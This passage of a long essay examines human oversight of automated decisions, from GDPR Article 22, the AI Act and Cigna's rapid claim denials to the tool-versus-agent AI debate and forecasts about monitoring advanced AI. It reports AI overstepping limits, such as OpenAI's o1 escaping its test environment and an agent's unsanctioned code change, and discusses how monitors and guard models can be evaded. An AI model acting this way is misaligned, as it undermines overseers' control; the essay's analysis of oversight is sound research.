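The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a version of this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and the general method, but kept the factors and their weights secret, and pointed out that its clients made the actual lending decisions. Those clients generally couldn't explain the scores because they didn't have the details, so she couldn't get an explanation from either company.

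The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, and the Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

This approach is sensible because it depends on what happens to applicants, not on who signs the letter. But the Court set no threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of refusals, like any high rate of agreement with software, can't show whether a bank's officers were thinking. The ruling helps applicants get explanations, but it doesn't make officers read more carefully.

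Other European courts have become less tolerant of nominal human involvement, according to *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025), a discussion on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW. In 2023, for example, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled largely in favour of a group of Uber drivers after finding that the company's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing them. Nobody had yet won such a challenge in Britain, according to the blog. British law now refers to "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person (*Article 22A*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

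### Article 14 of the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software for credit scoring, hiring and some public services. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

Developers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. But the bias persists despite training, so awareness is a weak remedy. A developer could also arguably comply by putting a warning on the screen.

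The strictest part of Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9 percent. But they are comparing the same two faces, and if the same lookalikes fool both, the figure could be close to 30 percent. If EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate, governments can also drop it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of its worst harm.

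### What applies in December 2026

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Since February 2025, in a softer form since July 2026 |
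| Article 14, for uses such as credit scoring and hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, for systems already on the market by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Article 14, for older systems meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The exemption for older systems covers a whole type and model rather than individual units. A bank could buy a credit-scoring program in 2029 and remain exempt if somebody had lawfully put an identical one on the market before December 2027. Suppliers therefore have a reason to release products early and avoid redesigning them, even when a redesign would make oversight easier.

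Article 22 may also change. In 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer start from a prohibition. A later draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

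### Green's two flaws

Some critics think such rules do harm even when organisations follow them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

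Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice, and often can't tell which is which. The second, which follows from the first, is that officials who believe a person will catch the errors may adopt software they would otherwise have rejected, and then blame the person when it fails. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that a program for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending was imperfect, but allowed judges to consider its estimate because they could use their discretion about the score. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions also give organisations an incentive to add a person who approves everything, since even nominal involvement may exempt the system.

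The evidence for the first objection is strong on average but has exceptions. Green cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their software's errors. The evidence for the second objection is weaker. Green shows that officials and courts cited human discretion when they defended these programs, but that doesn't prove they would have abandoned the programs without it.

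Some failures also have little to do with people's abilities, and happen because workplaces discourage people from using their judgement. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a Polish program that sorted job seekers into three groups, each entitled to different help. Between 2014 and 2019, job centre advisers could legally change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which wrongly accused welfare recipients of owing money, staff were supposed to check the automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more.

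An experiment by the European Commission's research centre supports the same conclusion. EDPS reports that 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair and others with recommendations from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who shares the employer's goals may therefore notice an unfair recommendation and still accept it if it is profitable.

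Green would keep human oversight, but a government agency would first have to justify the software in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the software without approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but evidence from before the launch can go out of date if the people overseeing the software later become less careful.

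### Someone to appeal to

Defenders of these rules can reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A named official has to give reasons, a court can hold that official responsible, and anyone harmed by a decision made with the software has someone to ask about it.

For some decisions, access to a person afterwards may be enough. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of an online application for a fishing licence. Little is lost if the computer refuses the application and the angler can soon appeal to a person. But according to the essay, such cases are fairly rare, because most official decisions require a reason when they are made.

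Appeals also give the reviewer a better chance of being useful. Suppose software refuses 1,000 loans and is wrong about 100 of them. If half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and a tenth of the others do, the reviewer hears 140 appeals, of which 50 should succeed. More than a third of the appeals involve an error, compared with a tenth of all refusals. But the other 50 wrongly refused applicants never appeal. Green similarly objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and may not have the knowledge or means to use it.

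Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop (2025)* warns that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control, and that the law may then make the overseer a scapegoat. A court could blame the Polish adviser whose name is on a decision, but it would do better to blame the manager who banned changes. The reply to Green is therefore a good argument for appeals and for holding managers responsible, but a much weaker one for having an officer click on every case.

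### Humanwashing

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, May 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. Companies also use the phrase "human in the loop" to sell products. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe companies that advertise a human in the loop without explaining what the human does or whether it makes any difference. The paper compares this with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment.

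They argue, in part, that the loop metaphor fits early robotics better than it fits a lending program. In early robotics, sensors sent signals to a controller, which sent instructions back to motors, and engineers could extend this circuit to include a human operator. A lending program has no such circuit. It takes in information from many places and produces a decision, so saying that a loan officer is "in the loop" doesn't specify what the officer sees, when the officer can intervene, or whether the intervention changes anything.

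Wilson and colleagues are right that the label explains little, although the narrower definition used here does at least settle whether the machine waits. They go too far in suggesting that any human involvement removes the GDPR's protection. After the SCHUFA judgment, a score can count as an automated decision even if a lender formally makes the decision afterwards, and much of the GDPR applies whether a person or a machine decides. They also do not measure how common humanwashing is. They propose surveys and observation of people at work to find out what reviewers actually do, which would be more useful than more argument about the metaphor.

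### 1.2 seconds

In health insurance, a reviewer's signature can mean very little. In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a large insurer, that compared the treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pairing wasn't on Cigna's list, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting the denials in batches of 50.

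At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take Cigna's doctors 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for two months. Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, and covered common, low-cost procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. That last point is fair, but a patient who has to pay the bill may avoid the next test. A doctor may also have nothing to add when a claim's only problem is a wrong code, which is a reason to let the software reject it openly and to make appeals easy. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal.

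Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let some of their claims go ahead without deciding whether the accusations were true. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified clinician must make that decision and consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

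Requiring a doctor to consider a patient's history is stronger than requiring a signature, because nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time. A doctor who takes 30 seconds and accepts nearly everything the software suggests would be harder to challenge, and regulators would have to inspect the insurer's records to notice. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to the many employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

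### Human judgement in weapons

The US Department of Defense has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including some defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision.

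The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and then let the weapon select its targets. What counts as "appropriate" therefore depends heavily on the officials who carry out the review.

Campaigners wanted a firmer standard, "meaningful human control", a phrase that Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace to a 2013 report by the British group Article 36. They say it requires people to understand how the system reaches its decisions, have an effective way to intervene, and remain responsible for the result. However, governments have never agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective. One philosophical version requires the system to respond to human reasons for and against acting, and a person to own the process behind the action. This version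 doesn't necessarily require constant control by an operator, so the two standards are closer than they sound. Meaningful human control mainly adds the requirement that the person have enough understanding and time to exercise real control.

In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the operators had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The operators made the final decision, but they had little chance of catching the system's error.

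Meaningful human control had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014, and a group of government experts later took it up, but Liu and Xu noted in 2025 that it was still not part of international humanitarian law. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement gave no further detail and didn't cover other weapons. Such a commitment also may not ensure meaningful control, since the Patriot's operators formally controlled the decision to fire.

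### What a rule could measure

Regulators could measure whether oversight works instead of asking whether it exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes a range of possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist might include whether the reviewer has the authority to override the system, a test the Polish job centres would have passed on paper.

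Several other measurements are possible, and each can mislead:

| Measurement | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | That nobody could have read the file | Reviewers can leave a file open without reading it |
| Share of recommendations overturned | Pressure to agree, if hardly anyone ever overturns one | Random overrides look the same as careful ones |
| Share of planted errors caught | Whether reviewers notice mistakes | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
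| Share of good recommendations spoiled | Whether reviewers do more harm than good | Somebody has to know the right answers |

The last two rows correspond to *r* and *s* in the break-even condition. Combined with the software's accuracy, they would show whether the reviewers improve the results. Time and override rates are easier to collect, but they are better for finding the worst cases, such as Cigna's, than for proving that a review is good.

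Testing with planted errors also requires a fairly large sample. If an officer actually catches half of all errors, a test with 20 planted ones could easily produce a score anywhere between 30 and 70 percent. With 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent. A bank that plants one error in every 100 recommendations would need ten months to collect 100 results from an officer who reviews 1,000 recommendations a month, but forty officers would produce 400 results in one month. The method therefore measures the bank's performance more reliably than any one officer's, which suits a law that puts the duty on the bank.

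A poor test result would also need to have consequences. The EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. If lawmakers combined this with a test, a bank whose officers caught too few errors would have to meet all the requirements for automated decisions, including people's right to contest those decisions, even if its officers formally approved each one.

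No regulator appears to have made such a test a legal condition for automated decisions and then checked whether the decisions improved. The nearest precedent is in airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners notice. The United States was using this method in 2015, when leaked results showed that undercover agents had got mock weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those agents were testing the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so their success doesn't show that the screeners' scores on planted images were wrong. But it is a good reason for regulators to run some unannounced tests of their own.

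## Can advanced AI be kept to giving advice?

Most oversight laws add a person to a system that can already act. An alternative is to build advanced AI that only gives advice, so that nothing happens until somebody acts on it. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have debated this idea since at least 2012, mostly under the name "tool AI".

### A map service for everything

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a small research charity that feared nobody could stop an AI far more intelligent than people from pursuing its goals. The charity wanted to work out how to give such an AI safe goals. Karnofsky thought switching one on would probably end in disaster, even if 100 experts had checked its goals. He preferred an AI with no goals.

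Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the answer. By his definition, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely results and some alternatives. For the baker's loan, a tool might show that lending $15,000 has the best expected return and what would happen at $20,000, while an agent would send the $15,000.

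Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all software, so they could probably do the same with a very intelligent AI. A tool might misunderstand a question, but it would have no reason to trick anybody, because it isn't instructed to bring about a result.

Some people objected that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and suggest what else to collect. People could let it skip review of particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. This concession is sensible, but drift usually starts this way. Mortgage lenders did much the same when they stopped sending underwriters the applications that the software accepted.

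### Finding a plan and checking it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the charity, replied that "just make suggestions" is simple to say in English, but a programmer still has to specify how the machine will find good suggestions and what counts as good.

Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and harder problems have far too many possible plans to check them all. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Anybody can count the moves in a solution, but it took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A machine that regularly finds better plans than people do would need to invent its own methods, probably including new programs. It would therefore already have much of what makes an agent dangerous before it displayed anything.

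People would also struggle to check the plans. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. Designers could try to make plans understandable by scoring an adviser on how closely the user's expectations match what happens. But the adviser could then score well by recommending that the baker close the shop, because the result is easy to foresee. If they score it on how pleased the baker is, flattery may score higher than good advice.

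Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally waits for human approval. People notice the programs that require their approval and forget the ones that don't, such as a car's stability control, which brakes individual wheels, and the software that rearranges a computer's memory.

The objection about checking is strong, but it doesn't apply equally to all advice. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a proof that a computer can verify. A laboratory can test a new drug before any patient takes it. Checking is hardest for plans that nobody can try on a small scale first, such as a new national economic policy. Yudkowsky himself allowed that an advisory system might be the best design. He also admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what people gain by approving a machine's suggestions. The break-even condition specifies this for simple decisions,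 but its implication here is discouraging, because a person who can't understand a plan will correct very few of its errors.

A tool could also become an agent without deceiving anyone. *Tools want to become agents*, a short essay, points out that the AI itself is one of the most useful resources available to someone asking it for a plan. If a bank asks for the cheapest way to collect overdue loans, the best plan may be to connect the AI to the bank's telephones and payment systems, and a manager who follows that advice turns the tool into an agent.

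### Would agents outcompete advisers?

The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools by being more valuable to their users and more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to prepare an action and a person takes ten minutes to review it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If the program becomes ten times faster, the two steps take one minute and ten minutes, and removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast. So the faster the program, the more speed is gained by removing the reviewer. Gwern added that people mostly want results. A traveller, for example, wants to arrive, and directions are a substitute for being taken there.

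The spread of coding agents supports this argument. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that an earlier prediction, that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe, has not come true. But adoption doesn't show that people think agents are safe in general, since developers can usually undo an agent's mistakes. Agents also haven't taken over everywhere. Airliners still have two pilots, and American car lenders barely changed their mix of human and machine decisions between 2018 and 2022. Gwern allowed that laws and fear of disaster might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but maintained that the pressure to adopt them would always exist. That is probably true, though almost no evidence could count against it. The argument's predictions are most reliable where speed is valuable and no rule restricts a firm's rivals.

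Gwern thought the argument about intelligence was more important. A program that can choose what to learn from may need much less data. Suppose borrowers default when repayments exceed some unknown share of their income. To find that share to within a tenth of a percentage point, a program needs roughly 1,000 randomly chosen past loans. If it can choose its examples, it needs only ten. It can start with a borrower whose repayments take 50 percent of income, try 25 or 75 percent next depending on whether that borrower defaulted, and keep halving the range. In problems like this, reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε random examples but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones.

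The same applies to computation and experiments. A program can spend longer on hard questions, or try something and learn from the result. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gave a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can choose just to answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to do that, which critics of agents doubt.

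The results by 2026 are mixed. Large language models got most of their general knowledge by predicting text that others had collected, which is close to the passive training that Gwern expected to fall behind. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern drew a different lesson from one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to imitate agents merely by predicting what people write. Since 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Leading models now decide how long to work on a problem, which pages to read and which tests to run, and they perform much better as a result.

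However, choosing which page to read is a much smaller power than choosing who gets a loan. A bank can let an AI choose what it reads and still require an officer to approve every payment. So the argument about intelligence defeats Karnofsky's design in which the data are fixed, but it doesn't show that an adviser must be able to send money.

An AI meant only for research can still end up taking actions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its engineers intend. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix something that was broken. The case shows that a model can use its tools in ways nobody planned. It doesn't show that a model without tools would act, since the testers had given o1 tools and accidentally left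 an opening.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, rejected the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent. He expected a large collection of services with limited tasks, including some that build new services. To design a spacecraft, one service would discuss what the client wants, another would write the specification, and others would propose designs and test them. Rival services would look for faults. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would have to act, but none would need broad goals of its own.

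Drexler disputed the claim that general agents must win out over AI services, arguing that customers pay for the work. If a set of services can do everything a general agent can, the agent offers "no compelling value" and adds risk. He also separated tactical decisions from strategic ones. A missile defence system can't wait for a person to decide, but a government usually has time to deliberate over defence policy. If a machine can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, so leaders lose little by making the final choice themselves.

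Drexler also had a partial answer to manipulative advice. Suppose plan A would earn the baker $10,000 but has a 50 percent chance of being adopted, while plan B would earn $7,000 and has a 90 percent chance. If designers score the adviser on actual results, A is worth $5,000 on average and B $6,300, so the adviser recommends B. It could raise its score further by exaggerating B's benefits. If designers instead score it on what a plan would earn if adopted, A scores higher and exaggerating doesn't help. But Drexler conceded that competition may favour whichever adviser users find more appealing, and developers often train models on users' reactions.

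The services did not develop quite as Drexler expected. One general model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions. In 2023 he acknowledged that this weakened his case, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But companies often give general models limited roles and use separate programs to check them, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. Claude Code's users also make most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions, which resembles the split between strategy and tactics.

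But Drexler's strategists may have less control than he suggests. He wrote that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". A leader who can't judge the options or tell what is missing from the list makes the decision in name only. Although Drexler argued that general agents aren't needed, he expected somebody to build them "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to.

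### An AI that only explains

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose two theories fit a borrower's record. One has an 80 percent chance of being right and predicts a 5 percent risk of default, and the other has a 20 percent chance and predicts a 30 percent risk. The Scientist AI would report 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30, or 10 percent. A system that used only the more likely theory would overconfidently report 5 percent.

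A forecaster can also influence events. If a prediction about an election changes how people vote, a system rewarded for accuracy during training might learn to make predictions that come true because it made them. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective independent of what happens after the AI answers. They would also ask the AI some questions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist.

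They see three uses for it: helping scientists, helping to design safer superintelligent AI, and guarding other AI systems. As a guard, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will do harm and block the action if the chance exceeds a limit set by people. The agent would then be acting under the control of another program, with no person in the loop. Even the best-known design for AI that doesn't act therefore allows for agents. In a talk the same April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) suggested that it might also be a path to building safe agents.

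*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI could not reliably block every harmful request sent to a more powerful model. Roughly, a user could disguise a request as a puzzle that the powerful model has time to solve but the Scientist AI does not. The paper also asks why anyone would use the untrusted model if the Scientist AI were just as capable. Gwern would answer that people want the work done. The paper's proof concerns the worst case, so a Scientist AI that misses some harmful requests could still stop most harm. The proof also concerns requests, whereas Bengio and colleagues mainly want to check proposed actions, which may be easier to judge.

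In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. The leading companies have not followed, and in late 2026 their strongest models all work as agents. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution that it would approach more closely. Their claim is about an ideal procedure, and testing the claim properly would require a system about as capable as the agents it is meant to guard.

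### A limit short of advice only

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues propose a less restrictive limit than keeping AI to advice. They rank systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and, above that, whether to continue to another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks grow with each increase in autonomy, but they would rule out only the highest level.

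A ban on fully autonomous agents would leave most useful agents legal, but in practice it is hard to tell which agents it would cover. Coding agents now routinely write and run new code. Whether they are "fully autonomous" depends on whether a restricted copy of the files, or a classifier that blocks dangerous commands, counts as a limit set in advance. The ban would cover few commercial products if these safeguards count, but if they don't, developers have long been building the agents it would prohibit. The group's later work also weakens the case for drawing the line just below full autonomy, because people who supervise less autonomous agents may stop paying attention too.

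### Companies that promise augmentation

Some AI companies still describe their aim in terms Engelbart would have recognised. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, said in February 2025 that it wanted to build systems that collaborate with people rather than focus solely on fully autonomous ones. Its first product, Tinker, came out that October and lets customers adapt existing models with their own training. A customer can use it to make a tutor that asks good questions or an agent that works without human involvement. The product doesn't contradict the company's aim, but it leaves the choice between augmentation and automation to the customer.

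Microsoft named its assistants Copilot, which suggests that the user is still the pilot. It kept the name when it added autonomous agents, which changed the user's role. In October 2024 it announced that customers would be able to build these agents with Copilot Studio, and it introduced ten of its own for jobs such as assessing sales leads.

In November 2025 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people, work within limits and mostly concentrate on particular fields. Microsoft's medical research partly fits that description. In a simulation of 304 difficult published cases, its diagnostic system chose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and got 85.5 percent right. Twenty-one doctors, working without books or colleagues, averaged 20 percent. Gwern thought that freedom to gather information would make AI more intelligent,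 and this system had that freedom, but a doctor could still decide on the treatment. The tests were simulated, though hospitals could later let such a system order real ones.

These are a few prominent companies, and a mission statement is weak evidence either way. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that companies build agents because customers want them. Companies that promise augmentation face the same demand for agents.

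### What a rule would have to forbid

Some obstacles to advice-only AI are technical and would remain even if only one company built AI. Its staff still couldn't check plans they didn't understand, reliably prevent persuasive but bad advice, or clearly separate gathering information from acting. The disadvantage of waiting for people and the pressure to satisfy customers' preferences are competitive problems, and a rule that binds every rival could reduce them, as the two-pilot minimum does for airlines.

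A law against all software that acts would ban spam filters and driverless taxis, so an advice-only rule would have to apply to AI above some level of ability, or to certain kinds of action. For the systems it covered, it would need several prohibitions:

| What the rule would forbid | Why | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the model pay, send, buy or delete | These are direct actions | A person carries out a harmful plan without understanding it |
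| Running the model's code before anyone has checked it | A program can act as soon as it runs | The check misses a fault |
| Unrestricted internet access | A request to a website can change something there | The model finds a gap in the restrictions |
| Adding software that carries out the model's suggestions | It turns an adviser into an agent | People do it privately |
| Approving suggestions in bulk | The person decides only in form | Reviewers read each one carelessly |

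The fourth prohibition is the hardest to enforce. Karnofsky relied on programmers being able to separate calculating from acting, but that separation also makes the two easy to rejoin. In 2023 hobbyists turned GPT-4 into a crude agent by feeding its suggestions to a program that carried them out and reported back. A company can cut off a customer who does this through its online service, but not someone who has downloaded the model, so the rule would probably also have to restrict the publication of very capable models. Karnofsky partly anticipated this problem. When people told him that somebody would build an agent to gain power, he replied that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

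A narrower rule would restrict less useful work and be easier to enforce. California already lets insurers use software to advise on whether care is medically necessary, but not to refuse it. Legislators could write similar rules for launching weapons or shutting down a power grid, and leave agents free to book flights and fix programs. Such a rule would apply to the organisation responsible for the decision, so an inspector would not have to find every copy of a model. The organisation would still need people who can tell good advice from bad, and would have to give them enough time to do it.

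## What does this history predict for oversight of advanced AI?

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 can act as well as advise, so people need ways to oversee them while they work. The four main ways are approving single actions, reviewing the code and research that AI produces, deciding whether to train or release a model, and stopping a running system. A company can lose one of these and keep the others, so a forecast about "human control" in general would be hard to test.

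| Kind of oversight | How often it comes up | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Approving single actions | Many times an hour | Underwriters checking each mortgage |
| Reviewing code and research | Many times a day | Second radiologists reading breast scans |
| Deciding whether to train or release a model | A few times a year | Regulators approving a two-person cockpit |
| Stopping a system | Rarely, and in a hurry | Plant operators taking over in an emergency |

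This history is most relevant to approving AI actions and reviewing code and research. Both involve many similar checks that mostly find nothing, so people's attention fades, and each check costs as much as the last but finds less. Because these problems come from how people and budgets work, they would arise with almost any reliable machine.

A decision to train a model is different, because it comes up too rarely for reviewers to get bored, and their salaries are tiny compared with the cost of training. Factories have long had emergency stops, but hardly ever on machines that might have a reason to avoid being stopped.

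### Approving single actions

By the end of 2028, people will probably approve very few of the actions that AI agents take. The exceptions will mainly be actions that nobody can undo, such as large payments, and those that the law reserves for a person. Coding is close to this point, since manual approval stopped being the default for most individual users of Claude Code in August 2026.

Laboratories are replacing approval with automated monitoring. OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives a figure of 20 percent for the computing power this kind of checking takes. That is a large amount, which counts against the economic argument that firms will skimp on verification. But OpenAI is using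 machines to do the checking, and it could hardly hire enough people to read everything its agents do.

A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can miss a problem, because that reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged.

This forecast would be wrong if companies went back to manual approval for ordinary work. They would have good reason to do so if somebody repeated Anthropic's experiment with planted commands and found that people caught, say, half of the dangerous commands the classifier missed, instead of 5 percent.

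### Reviewing code and research

Google DeepMind's figures may be weaker evidence of human control than they first appear. In October 2026 the company reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that by September AI was making 91.3 percent of code changes. A request to merge changes into the main program counted as autonomous if AI had done nearly all the work with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Only 11.9 percent of requests met that definition, leaving 88.1 percent that did not.

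This definition counts instructions, so it doesn't measure review. A change can count as autonomous even if an engineer gives the agent one instruction and spends an hour reading the result, while a change that took four instructions doesn't count even if the engineer merges it unread. Across Google, AI generated 25 percent of new code in October 2024 and 75 percent by 2026, all of it reviewed by human developers, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The company's statement doesn't show how closely the developers read the code.

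It is also unclear how much AI is speeding up the research itself. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible, because AI can help a great deal with some steps while a training run still takes months. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about the company's products, so he had a reason to sound enthusiastic.

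Anthropic may be further along. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company from the inside that autumn. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

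Research is harder to review than code, because there is often no quick test of whether an idea is right. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas a new bottleneck in science. Suppose agents propose 200 ways to train a model more cheaply, and an expert needs a day to assess each one. Most laboratories would not spend 200 working days on this. They would have a program rank the ideas and ask the expert to assess the top ten. The expert would still make the final choice, but the program would have rejected 190 ideas that no person had looked at.

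People will probably read a shrinking share of what AI produces, but will keep choosing the main directions of research for longer. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes reviewed by a person fell by 21 percentage points in 28 months. At that rate, it would be about 44 percent by the end of 2028. One company is weak evidence for a specific number, but it seems reasonable to forecast that the share will be less than half at the leading laboratories by then.

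This prediction would be wrong if several laboratories published figures showing that people still read most code changes at the end of 2028, even though output had kept growing. Those figures would have to measure how many changes people read, which the 88 percent figure does not do.

Human review that remains after automation can still matter. In 2026, a human reviewer refused an AI agent's unsanctioned change to a software project, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

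### Deciding what to train and release

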